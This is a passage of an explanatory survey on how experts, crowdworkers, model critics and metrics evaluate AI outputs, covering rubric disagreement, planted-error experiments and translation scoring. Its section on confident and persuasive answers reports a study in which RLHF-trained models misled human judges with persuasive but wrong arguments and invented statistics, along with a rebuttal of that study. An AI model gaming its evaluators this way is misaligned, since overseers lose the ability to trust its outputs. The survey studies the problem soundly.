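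true quality = weighted score on the listed criteria + weighted score on the missing criteria

The error in the direction of each training step then has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding an important criterion lowers that limit. This assumes that quality is a sum of separate parts. If the problem is how the parts fit together, as when an answer about limewater is cluttered with asides, a longer checklist may not help and could encourage more clutter.

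Another option is to test a revised rubric before using it. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) generates pairs of replies, has a language model compare them, and uses the results to choose between versions of a rubric. The method also discourages unnecessary criteria. Its weakness is that the language model may misjudge replies whose quality it can't verify, such as complex code.

Both of these methods used language models in place of human critics. RubricBench's results suggest that experts would notice requirements that the models miss, but neither study tested whether experts' comments lead to better criteria. After a revision, a model that scored 75% on the old checklist may score lower on the new one without having become worse, so developers have to regrade the earlier replies before they can compare models.

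## Disagreement among trained critics

Two qualified people may score the same reply differently even after a project has closed the gaps in its rubric and trained every annotator to use it. Suppose one pharmacist gives a reply about paracetamol 6 out of 7 and another gives it 2. The difference could have at least four sources.

| Source | How the pharmacists come to differ | What reduces the difference |
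|---|---|---|
| Slip of attention | One overlooks that the reply says "ten tablets" | Feedback, check items, a second reading |
| Strictness | Both see the same faults, but one always takes off more points | Training on shared examples, or a statistical correction |
| Ambiguous criterion | The rubric asks for "suitable warnings", and only one counts "ask a pharmacist" | A clearer criterion |
| Values or professional school | One thinks a chatbot may state doses, while the other thinks it should always refer the user to a professional | A decision about whose view the project adopts |

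*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) proposes a similar division. It recommends retraining, feedback or removal for annotators who did not follow the instructions, and better instructions where the wording leaves the answer open. It also separates items that lack the information needed for a verdict. If a user never gives their age, two pharmacists may disagree because they imagine different users, and more training won't settle who is right.

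Training can reduce accidental errors and differences in how strictly annotators score. Once the team has chosen an interpretation of a criterion, training can also teach everyone to apply it. It can't resolve differences in values, although it may lead some annotators to score against their own judgement.

Finding out why two critics disagree takes more than their two scores. Repeated ratings by the same critic expose slips, a critic's average score over many replies shows how strict they are, and written reasons help to distinguish an unclear criterion from a difference in values. Few studies collect all three kinds of evidence.

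### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Some of the lowest agreement among experts is in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies by four models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised using the rubric together for 90 minutes, then independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm.

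The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for active listening, and they count anything below 0.40 as poor. However, the scores were on average only about half a point from the mean for the reply. Like kappa, ICC can be low simply because most replies deserve similar scores.

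The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.60 points from the mean for each), and least about replies on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.46).

Part of the disagreement seems to be a difference in strictness. Psychiatrist A gave an average score of 4.19, B 3.76 and C 3.64. On boundaries, A and C were 1.7 points apart, and C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Interviews after the scoring showed that C gave a high grade only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

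The team could probably get A and C to agree on almost every reply by rewriting the criterion as "States that it is an AI and not a professional", but someone would have to choose C's standard over A's.

Jafari and colleagues attribute the psychiatrists' scores to three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A looked first for direct harm, B asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and C stressed cultural context. The interviews make this explanation plausible, but with only one psychiatrist per outlook, we can't tell whether the differences reflect professional schools or personal habits. Nobody scored a reply twice, so we also don't know how much of the disagreement came from scoring slips. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats a high harm score as a sign of more harm. We therefore can't tell whether C, who gave the highest harm scores, found the replies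 more or less dangerous than the others did.

In the paper, Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, where 0 means chance-level agreement. This is weaker evidence than it appears for the researchers' conclusion that when one psychiatrist scored high, others scored low, because a steady gap in strictness alone can make alpha negative. If one person gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though they never ranked two replies in opposite orders.

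Trained critics seem to find it especially hard to agree on overall preferences. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts choosing between replies based on cognitive behavioural therapy agreed about as often as chance would predict. When they rated how far a single principle of the therapy applied, the highest alpha was 0.43.

### How much disagreement is removable

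*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round of ratings for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Fifteen licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations after little training, and pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 57% of the time. The researchers blamed the limited training and unclear answer options.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round. Six clinicians trained together, used a revised rubric with a 30-item form and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Across 90 conversations, alpha was 0.77, and 229 of 1,350 pairs of ratings (17%) differed.

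Much of the disagreement in the first round could therefore be removed, though the clinicians, conversations and rubric all changed along with the training. The six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and may have shared an outlook, whereas Jafari and colleagues had chosen psychiatrists for their different orientations.

Even in the second round, the three clinicians who judged each conversation split two to one on 25% of the ratings. The most common mismatch was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale. The scoring rule may explain some of these cases, because the worst behaviour a clinician ticks decides the rating. Overlooking one sentence can therefore move the rating from one end to the other.

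Differences in annotators' strictness matter less in some projects than in others. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, perhaps because a yes-or-no question leaves less room for strictness to vary than a five-point scale does.

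The criterion accounted for another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to chance. This overstates the disagreement because their model has no separate term for the reply, so the remainder also includes real differences in quality that both physicians recognised.

In this study, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's message lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where medicine itself had no settled answer, so physicians can evidently agree on how a chatbot should handle an open question. Adding the missing details to test conversations might reduce disagreement, but these categories explained only about 3% of it. Adding them would also make the tests less realistic, because real users leave details out.

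No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement could come from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis for only 53% of breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality. Software maintainers have likewise rejected human-written code that their projects had once accepted.

### Safety ratings from different groups

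Experts share training that most users lack. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) recruited people of different ages, genders and ethnic groups in the United States to study how views of safety vary in a wider population. In the part of the data set with the most ratings per conversation, 104 people judged the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply.

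About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Which group of raters agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest agreement on a measure that corrects for chance, and white raters had the highest on two measures of how concentrated the answers were.

The crowd's majority verdict also contradicted the label from Google's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert saw a danger and the majority did not. The experts write the guidelines for safety ratings, so they may have recognised violations that other people missed. They may also have applied company rules that many users would not share.

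Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere differences from mistakes and poor task design. They removed 19 people for signs of careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. That is sensible, but it could also exclude a few sincere people with unusual views.

### When more than one rating is defensible

Disagreement is also common when annotators choose between ordinary chatbot replies. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found divided preferences on 39% of the pairs in one public data set and 24% in another. After reading samples, they estimated that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, format or an unclear request, though they did not ask the annotators for their reasons. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the replies ran to 356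 and 53 words. It would not be a mistake to prefer either one.

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on such data favoured one reply about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. A chatbot trained with these models' scores could learn one group's taste as if everyone shared it.

The answer form can create disagreement. Suppose two annotators both think a crude joke could reasonably count as toxic or not toxic. If each must pick one answer, they may pick different ones despite holding the same view. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting annotators select every answer they consider reasonable. When the researchers compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual validation method chose a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their approach chose.

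### Five ways to combine verdicts

Most projects still need one verdict per reply. Suppose a user who weighs 42 kg asks for the daily paracetamol limit, and the chatbot gives the usual eight tablets. Two pharmacists score the reply 6 out of 7. The third gives it 2 and writes, "Someone this light may need a lower limit." The third is right, and the other two overlooked the weight. If the project accepts any reply that scores at least 4, this one passes whether the project uses the mean score (4.7) or the median (6).

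| Treatment | Result | What it throws away |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 4.7, accepted | The split between high and low scores |
| Majority vote | Accepted by two to one | The minority's verdict and the reason for it |
| Discussion to consensus | Probably rejected, once the others notice the weight | The independence of the verdicts |
| Senior adjudicator | Depends on whether the adjudicator notices the weight | The judgement of anyone the adjudicator overrules |
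| Correction for strictness | 4.7, accepted | Steady differences between annotators, even if the strictest one is right |

When two of three annotators accept a reply and the third catches a problem, a majority vote records the reply as "accepted", just as if all three had approved. A model trained on that label learns that the reply was good, and a model judge that catches the problem is marked wrong.

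Majority votes also discard correct warnings in practice. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic eye damage, then discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. The majority vote before discussion had missed 11.9% of the cases that the consensus rated moderate or worse. Some disagreements were about dust spots that resembled disease. Others were about vague boundaries between grades, which the specialists defined more precisely as they talked. Discussion can therefore correct mistakes and clarify ambiguous criteria.

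However, the consensus came from the same three specialists, so a persuasive colleague may sometimes have persuaded the others to accept a wrong judgement. Jafari and colleagues similarly object to longer calibration because they fear it would measure conformity rather than professional judgement.

A senior adjudicator costs less if the project uses that person only for disagreements that matter. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), two specialists graded each image up to three times before a senior colleague decided. The team did not resolve disagreements between "no disease" and "mild disease", so that the specialists could concentrate on patients who might need a referral. Seniority may change few verdicts, though. In the second round of VERA-MH, the doctoral-level psychologist dissented in only 7 of 113 two-to-one splits.

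Correcting for strictness helps most when different people score different replies. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use the many-facet Rasch model, which they apply to ratings of hate speech. For chatbot replies, it would be:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality of the reply − difficulty of the criterion − strictness of the annotator − threshold for score k

P(k) is the probability that the annotator gives score k. One extra unit of strictness divides the odds of the higher score by about 2.7. The model estimates strictness from replies that several annotators scored, then uses it to compare a reply that only a strict annotator saw with one that only a lenient annotator saw. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) takes a similar approach. The correction doesn't change the average in the example because all three pharmacists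 scored the reply. The basic model gives each annotator a single level of strictness, which would not fit psychiatrist C, who was far stricter on boundaries than on most other factors.

The Rasch model can also reveal a faulty scale when raters agree closely. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate comments, the models' agreement on whether a comment called for violence was high (alpha = 0.758). Yet the thresholds between the answer options were out of order, so a higher rating did not reliably mean a stronger call for violence.

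Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical method estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that the method treats disagreement as a nuisance. It can give less weight to an annotator who often disagrees with all the others, even if they disagree because they notice more.

### Unfit as a standard, or information to keep?

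The case against using such labels as a standard starts from what a low ICC means: a score depends more on who gave it, and on chance, than on the reply. Adding raters helps, but slowly. The ICC of an average of *n* people's scores is:

n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

A project would need 4 psychiatrists per reply for active listening and 16 for boundaries to reach 0.60, which Jafari and colleagues count as good. Few projects could afford 16. With fewer, a developer might release a model that another panel would have rejected, and a model judge could look accurate only because its ratings matched one psychiatrist's standard. On this view, developers should not use labels with such low agreement to train a safety filter or decide a release.

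The opposing argument is that a single label would be false. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes errors, such as misread instructions, from variation due to real ambiguity and subjectivity, which it says "cannot and should not be eliminated". If A and C both hold defensible views about boundaries, forcing them to agree would make the data more consistent but less accurate. The disagreement is also useful. Jafari and colleagues suggest that replies which divide experts should trigger closer human oversight, and that annotators should state their clinical outlook before they start. A project that has averaged the scores and discarded the originals can do neither.

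Both arguments fail if they treat all disagreement alike. The two pharmacists who overlooked the user's weight made a mistake, and recording their split with the third as a difference of opinion would treat that mistake as equal to a correct warning. The dispute between psychiatrists A and C is different, because more ratings would measure it more precisely but not resolve it. A project that keeps every verdict with its written reason can correct mistakes like the pharmacists' and identify disputes like the psychiatrists'. It still has to decide whether its chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, and averaging A's and C's scores would set a standard that neither of them holds.

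## Experiments with known errors

Agreement studies cannot reveal a fault that every critic misses. If three pharmacists all overlook a missing warning, for example, they still agree perfectly. To count such misses, researchers need to know what is wrong with an output before anyone reviews it, and the surest way is to plant the error themselves.

Suppose a team takes a correct reply about paracetamol, changes "eight tablets" to "ten" and deletes the sentence about the cold remedy. Ten pharmacists then review the reply. If six object to the number and two ask about the cold remedy, recall is 60% for the wrong dose and 20% for the omission. Measuring precision takes more work because a pharmacist may complain about something the team did not plant, and somebody then has to decide whether the complaint is justified.

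### Help from model-written critiques

OpenAI used planted errors in two early experiments on whether a language model's critiques help people find faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues gave annotators summaries of passages of a few thousand words. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. The annotators listed every flaw they could find, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

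Annotators with help listed about 50% more flaws than those without. They found nothing to criticise in 22% of the model-written summaries, compared with 46% for annotators without help. These results alone do not prove that the help worked, because annotators could have accepted incorrect critiques.

The researchers therefore had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Annotators working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and those with help found it 45% of the time. The people who wrote the summaries also judged whether the critiques were valid. They accepted 73% of the critiques written without help and 71% of those written with it, so help raised recall with almost no loss of precision.

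Even with help, the annotators missed more than half of the hidden flaws. They had instructions to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which may be why they missed some. Most of the extra critiques concerned minor flaws, and the largest increase was in complaints that a summary had left something out. Annotators could check such a complaint against the passage, an option that reviewers of many chatbot replies lack.

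McAleese and colleagues applied the same idea to computer code by training CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, mostly on code with planted bugs. Contractors edited subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran an existing model critic on the altered code and were asked to make sure it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

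CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed Python code for OpenAI. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the language. The bugs were selected from ones that a model critic sometimes missed, which should have put the models at a disadvantage and makes their lead more convincing. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower recall mainly to shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in specialist knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries. They also say that some people could surely outperform the models.

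One example shows both the strength and the weakness of CriticGPT. A program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged a real security hole: another folder whose path began the same way would pass the check. It also criticised the program for opening files only for reading, although the task had not asked for anything else.

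Such false or trivial complaints were much more common in the models' critiques than in the contractors'. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones, so a developer has to balance recall against precision. Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

The contractors in these teams mostly filtered the model's comments, keeping some and deleting others, and less often added their own. There may have been little left to add, or having a ready-made critique may have discouraged them from looking further.

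McAleese and colleagues also tested the critics on natural errors, which earlier contractors had noticed in ChatGPT's code during normal work. Other contractors compared critiques of the same code without knowing their source. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human's in 63% of cases, and a team's to a human's in 60%.

The critic was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on replies from ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Where the critic reported a problem, they asked people to review the reply again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the reply's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave a "flawless" reply a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The gap overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers notice problems,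 because the critic had also selected replies that were more likely to have them.

Help from the critic made no significant difference on difficult competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either. The researchers had generated many programs to find pairs that people could not easily tell apart, and a single model-written critique seldom identified the bug.

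The form of the help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people had the narrower task of checking whether an AI's factual statements were true. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. For a reply about paracetamol, this would mean showing the reviewer the dosing leaflet rather than the words "this reply is wrong".

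### When the critique itself is wrong

A second reviewer who starts from an existing critique has to remove its mistakes and add what it missed. Riley and colleagues at Google tested both tasks with professional translators. The translators reviewed error annotations on news translations without knowing where the annotations came from. The table gives their changes as a percentage of the errors already marked.

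| Change | Language pair | Own annotations | Another translator's | An automatic system's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Chinese–English | 11% | 25% | 29% |
| Deleted | English–German | 10% | 21% | 25% |
| Added | Chinese–English | 30% | 59% | 174% |
| Added | English–German | 41% | 55% | 202% |

The translators marked far more new errors than they deleted, even when reviewing their own annotations, which suggests that a first reading misses many errors. But nobody knew the true number of errors, so some of the additions could be wrong. Riley and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by comparing how separate groups of translators ranked two translations of the same sentence. After both groups had made a second pass, their agreement rose from 53% to about 57% for Chinese–English and from 57% to about 65% for English–German. Most of the additions were therefore probably real errors,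 although the groups could also have agreed on some mistaken ones.

To test whether reviewers trust existing annotations too much, the researchers planted false ones. In one document per language pair, they marked random stretches of one or two tokens (words or parts of words) as major errors, avoiding anything a translator had already marked. Reviewers left 13% of these false errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. Individual reviewers differed widely. The median reviewer kept 9% and 14% respectively, but one English–German reviewer kept 79%.

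A few of the random marks may have landed on real faults that the first translators had missed, but that could not plausibly account for 79%. A project would gain little from having this reviewer check other people's work, and planting annotations is an easy way to detect such a problem.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in a model judge's scores. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had moved some of the judge's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

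The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers kept for analysis, and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct verdicts. An error counted as caught if an expert rated their agreement with the verdict at 1 or 2 out of 5. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, the largest. A verdict counted as correct if it was within one point of the reference score, so some of the false alarms may have been reasonable objections.

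The experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct verdict. The low rate after planted errors is not in itself a failure, because experts who believe a verdict is wrong should keep their score.

On verdicts that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the judge's comments. However, one researcher had set the reference after reading those comments. Measured against references built only from the experts' first scores, the gain was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group scored the videos twice without the judge, so repetition may also explain some of the gain.

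### Confident and persuasive answers

An output's tone can also make its errors harder to see. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked whether each reply contained a factual error, and could check with Wikipedia or Google. For reference, the researchers carefully annotated a subset themselves.

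| Tone of the reply | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found one | Most that the crowdworkers can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the first rate by the second, which assumes that every error the crowdworkers reported was real. On that generous assumption, they caught about a fifth of the errors in ordinary replies and fewer than a tenth in assertive ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers' subset had only 300 replies across five styles, about 60 per style. The errors also occurred naturally, and the researchers could have missed some or been influenced by the tone themselves.

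Carelessness does not explain the low figures well. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers included replies written for a different prompt, and the crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. However, the crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in these replies, even though answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. This resembles the halo effect in employee appraisals, but with a bad impression instead of a good one.

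If people reward confident answers, a model trained on their judgments may learn to sound right instead of being right. To test this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that uses a reward model, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers could check the answers in both tasks.

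The 35 people who judged the story answers had three minutes for each answer, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each program. The table shows how often they approved a wrong answer.

| Task | Training score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | Reward model made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about stories | Reward model based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
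| Programming | Whether the program passed two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the judges caught 59% of the wrong answers (their recall) before the models were trained and only 35% afterwards. The models' answers were hardly more accurate than before. The judges put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes for the story questions both times and spending slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

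The trained models defended their wrong answers better than the earlier model did. One invented statistics that a judge cited as the reason for agreeing. Others argued consistently for the wrong option, whereas the earlier model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The programs also became harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests, which were usually simple. One faulty program passed every test that a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set.

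Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up caused much of this effect. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained received a version cut so heavily that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the text lacked the information needed to answer the question. Under these conditions, the model could not learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue persuasively.

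Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the gaming did not return. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

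This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It matters less for the finding that judges approved more wrong answers when the arguments were more convincing, which holds however the models learned to write them. The time limit probably made the judges easier to fool, since nobody can read a story of several thousand words closely in three minutes. The judges also gave only a confidence level, and Wen and colleagues leave open whether judges who gave more detailed feedback would be harder to mislead.

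### Automated reviewers of research papers

In many of the newer experiments, researchers plant errors in scientific papers and test whether AI systems find them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for mistakes in AI papers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, on conference submissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested frontier models and two commercial review tools on psychology papers.

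| Study | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| *To Err Is Human* | 90 | 60% |
| Alharbi | 145 | 12%, or 22% with an instruction to verify claims |
| Litvak | 100 | 30% for the worst system, 71% for the best, 93% for all combined |

The differences are partly due to the systems tested. Alharbi's two models are well behind the current frontier, so their low figures are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. Telling the models to cross-check claims nearly doubled their recall, so a developer who tests a model judge with only one prompt could badly underestimate it.

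Detection also depends on the type of error. One of Alharbi's models caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08. A reader can spot that contradiction within one sentence. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. A reviewer has to compare separate parts of the paper to find those.

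Litvak's combined figure shows that different systems miss different errors, so a developer can gain recall by using several. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake, which left no wrong sentence to notice. The missing warning about the cold remedy is also an omission, so a developer may not find it even with more model judges.

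Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the system with the highest recall may also have raised the most of them. *To Err Is Human* measured precision by having researchers check 316 mistakes that the AI checker reported in 60 published papers. They confirmed 263 of them, or 83%.

These figures cover only automated reviewers, so they do not show whether experts would have found the remaining errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) offers a partial comparison, in which human and AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers. Each group may therefore catch faults that the other misses, but they may also have been looking for different things, and a flagged paragraph is not necessarily faulty.

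Models sometimes match or exceed experts in recall. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions with expert annotations, reports that the frontier models of the time matched or exceeded conservative estimates of expert performance on most of its data sets. When reasoning has a checkable answer, a developer can no longer assume that a human expert will find errors better than a model.

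### How planted errors differ from natural ones

A planted error can be easier to find than a natural one because the edit disrupts the surrounding text. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model inserted contradictions into papers, and people read 50 of them. They judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, while only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A reviewer might notice an awkward transition without understanding the contradiction, which would inflate measured recall.

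Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones. The bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT were more severe than the natural bugs and harder for people to spot, partly because the contractors were trying to get them past a critic. The natural bugs were unusually easy to spot because the researchers could include only those that a person had already noticed.

The choice of errors affected the comparison between people and models. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural ones. Training on planted bugs also led CriticGPT to leave out types of error that were rare among them.

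Natural errors still require a reference judgment. *FindTheFlaws* found that the location of an error can be ambiguous even when experts know both the correct answer and the flawed one. If a derivation has a doubtful assumption in its second line and a false result in its fifth, two experts may mark different lines, and a reviewer who names either could be scored as wrong.

Experiments also contain far more errors than a good model's normal output, which makes precision look higher. In the study by Dong and colleagues, about a quarter of the analysed verdicts were planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct verdicts, so about 59% of their objections were correct. If only 50 of 1,000 verdicts were wrong, experts working at the same rates would catch 22 errors and raise 95 false alarms, so only about 19% of their objections would be correct.

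Researchers also tend to plant errors that they can verify. Dong and colleagues excluded any that an expert could detect only with subject knowledge from outside the video. But one of the videos already contained an unplanted error of that kind. Its narration placed DNA copying in the first stage of meiosis, when it happens before meiosis begins. The model judge flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough biology to judge it.

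## Expert critique and automated scores in translation and prose

Planted errors can be used to measure how much a reviewer finds, but developers mostly have to judge ordinary outputs, whose faults nobody knows in advance. Studies that compare experts with automated scores on such outputs usually treat the experts' verdict as correct. An automated score can then be shown to be more accurate than the experts only if somebody re-reads the text and finds something they missed, and few studies include that step.

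### Translators, crowdworkers and metrics

The founding comparison is a study of machine translation by Freitag and colleagues, which also produced the standard MQM weights. They took ten translations of each text from WMT's 2020 competition. People wrote three of the ten for English to German and two for Chinese to English, and machines produced the rest. For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors with MQM, and six others scored the same translations from 0 to 6, as did crowdworkers. WMT had published its own human ratings, which came from crowdworkers for Chinese to English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English to German.

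The table shows where each human translation ranked among the ten.

| Human translation | WMT's ratings | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German, A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English, A | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English, B | 9 (of 9) | 7 | 2 | 2 |

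Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowdworkers did not, although they used the same 0-to-6 scale as one of those groups, so the scale can't explain the difference. The crowdworkers' average scores for the ten Chinese–English translations ranged only from 4.83 to 5.11, which suggests that they saw little difference in quality. The professionals also had the advantage of three raters per segment, compared with one for the crowdworkers.

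The paraphrase is the clearest example of what the other raters missed. Linguists had reworded an existing German translation as much as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures. WMT's raters ranked it last, while the professionals ranked it third, ahead of all the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues take this as evidence that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate. MQM annotators must highlight an error before deducting points, which makes it harder to penalise a translation just for being free.

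Almost every automatic metric that Freitag and colleagues examined agreed with the MQM ranking more closely than WMT's crowdsourced human ratings did. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Which metrics looked best also depended on which human ratings they were compared with, so a developer who had picked a metric because it matched WMT's ratings could easily have picked a poor one.

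However, the metrics did well only when they were ranking machines against each other. The table gives their average agreement with the MQM ranking.

| Translations ranked | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translations only | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Machine and human translations | 0.12 | 0.16 |

A tau of 0.64 means that a metric put about 82% of the pairs in the same order as the experts did. At 0.12 it is 56%, only slightly better than chance. For Chinese to English, the researchers had added just one human translation to the eight machine ones. Tau would have been about 0.57 if every metric had ranked the human translation first, as the experts did, and about 0.12 if every metric had ranked it last. The actual figure was 0.16, which suggests that a typical metric ranked it near the bottom. A likely reason is that most metrics give higher scores to translations that resemble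 a reference translation, and a second translator chooses different words.

Unlike a metric that returns a single number, the experts' annotations also show where the quality gap came from and which faults were more common in the human work. For English to German, the machine translations received 4.3 times as many penalty points for mistranslation as the human ones, and for Chinese to English 1.9 times as many. In both language pairs, the human translators more often added content that was not in the source, and from Chinese they also left more out. Freitag and colleagues suggest that translators sometimes sacrifice accuracy for fluency.

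Metrics were also poor at identifying bad segments, with an average tau of only 0.23 for English to German and 0.30 for Chinese to English. The two groups of professionals ranked the systems in nearly the same order, but their scores for single segments correlated at only about 0.5. A stable expert ranking therefore takes a lot of annotation. Freitag and colleagues estimate that coming close to the ranking from the full data takes 951 MQM ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

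### Translation scores in 2025 and 2026

By 2020, some translation metrics, such as COMET, were learning from human ratings instead of only comparing words. Language models can now also mark error spans, and *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a model-based evaluator that detects them as well as experts do, at roughly a twentieth of the cost.

Matching experts may be a modest standard. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that on some tasks, models agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but that this agreement was low. If two translators mark largely different errors in the same text, a model can match their level of agreement and still miss much of what either found.

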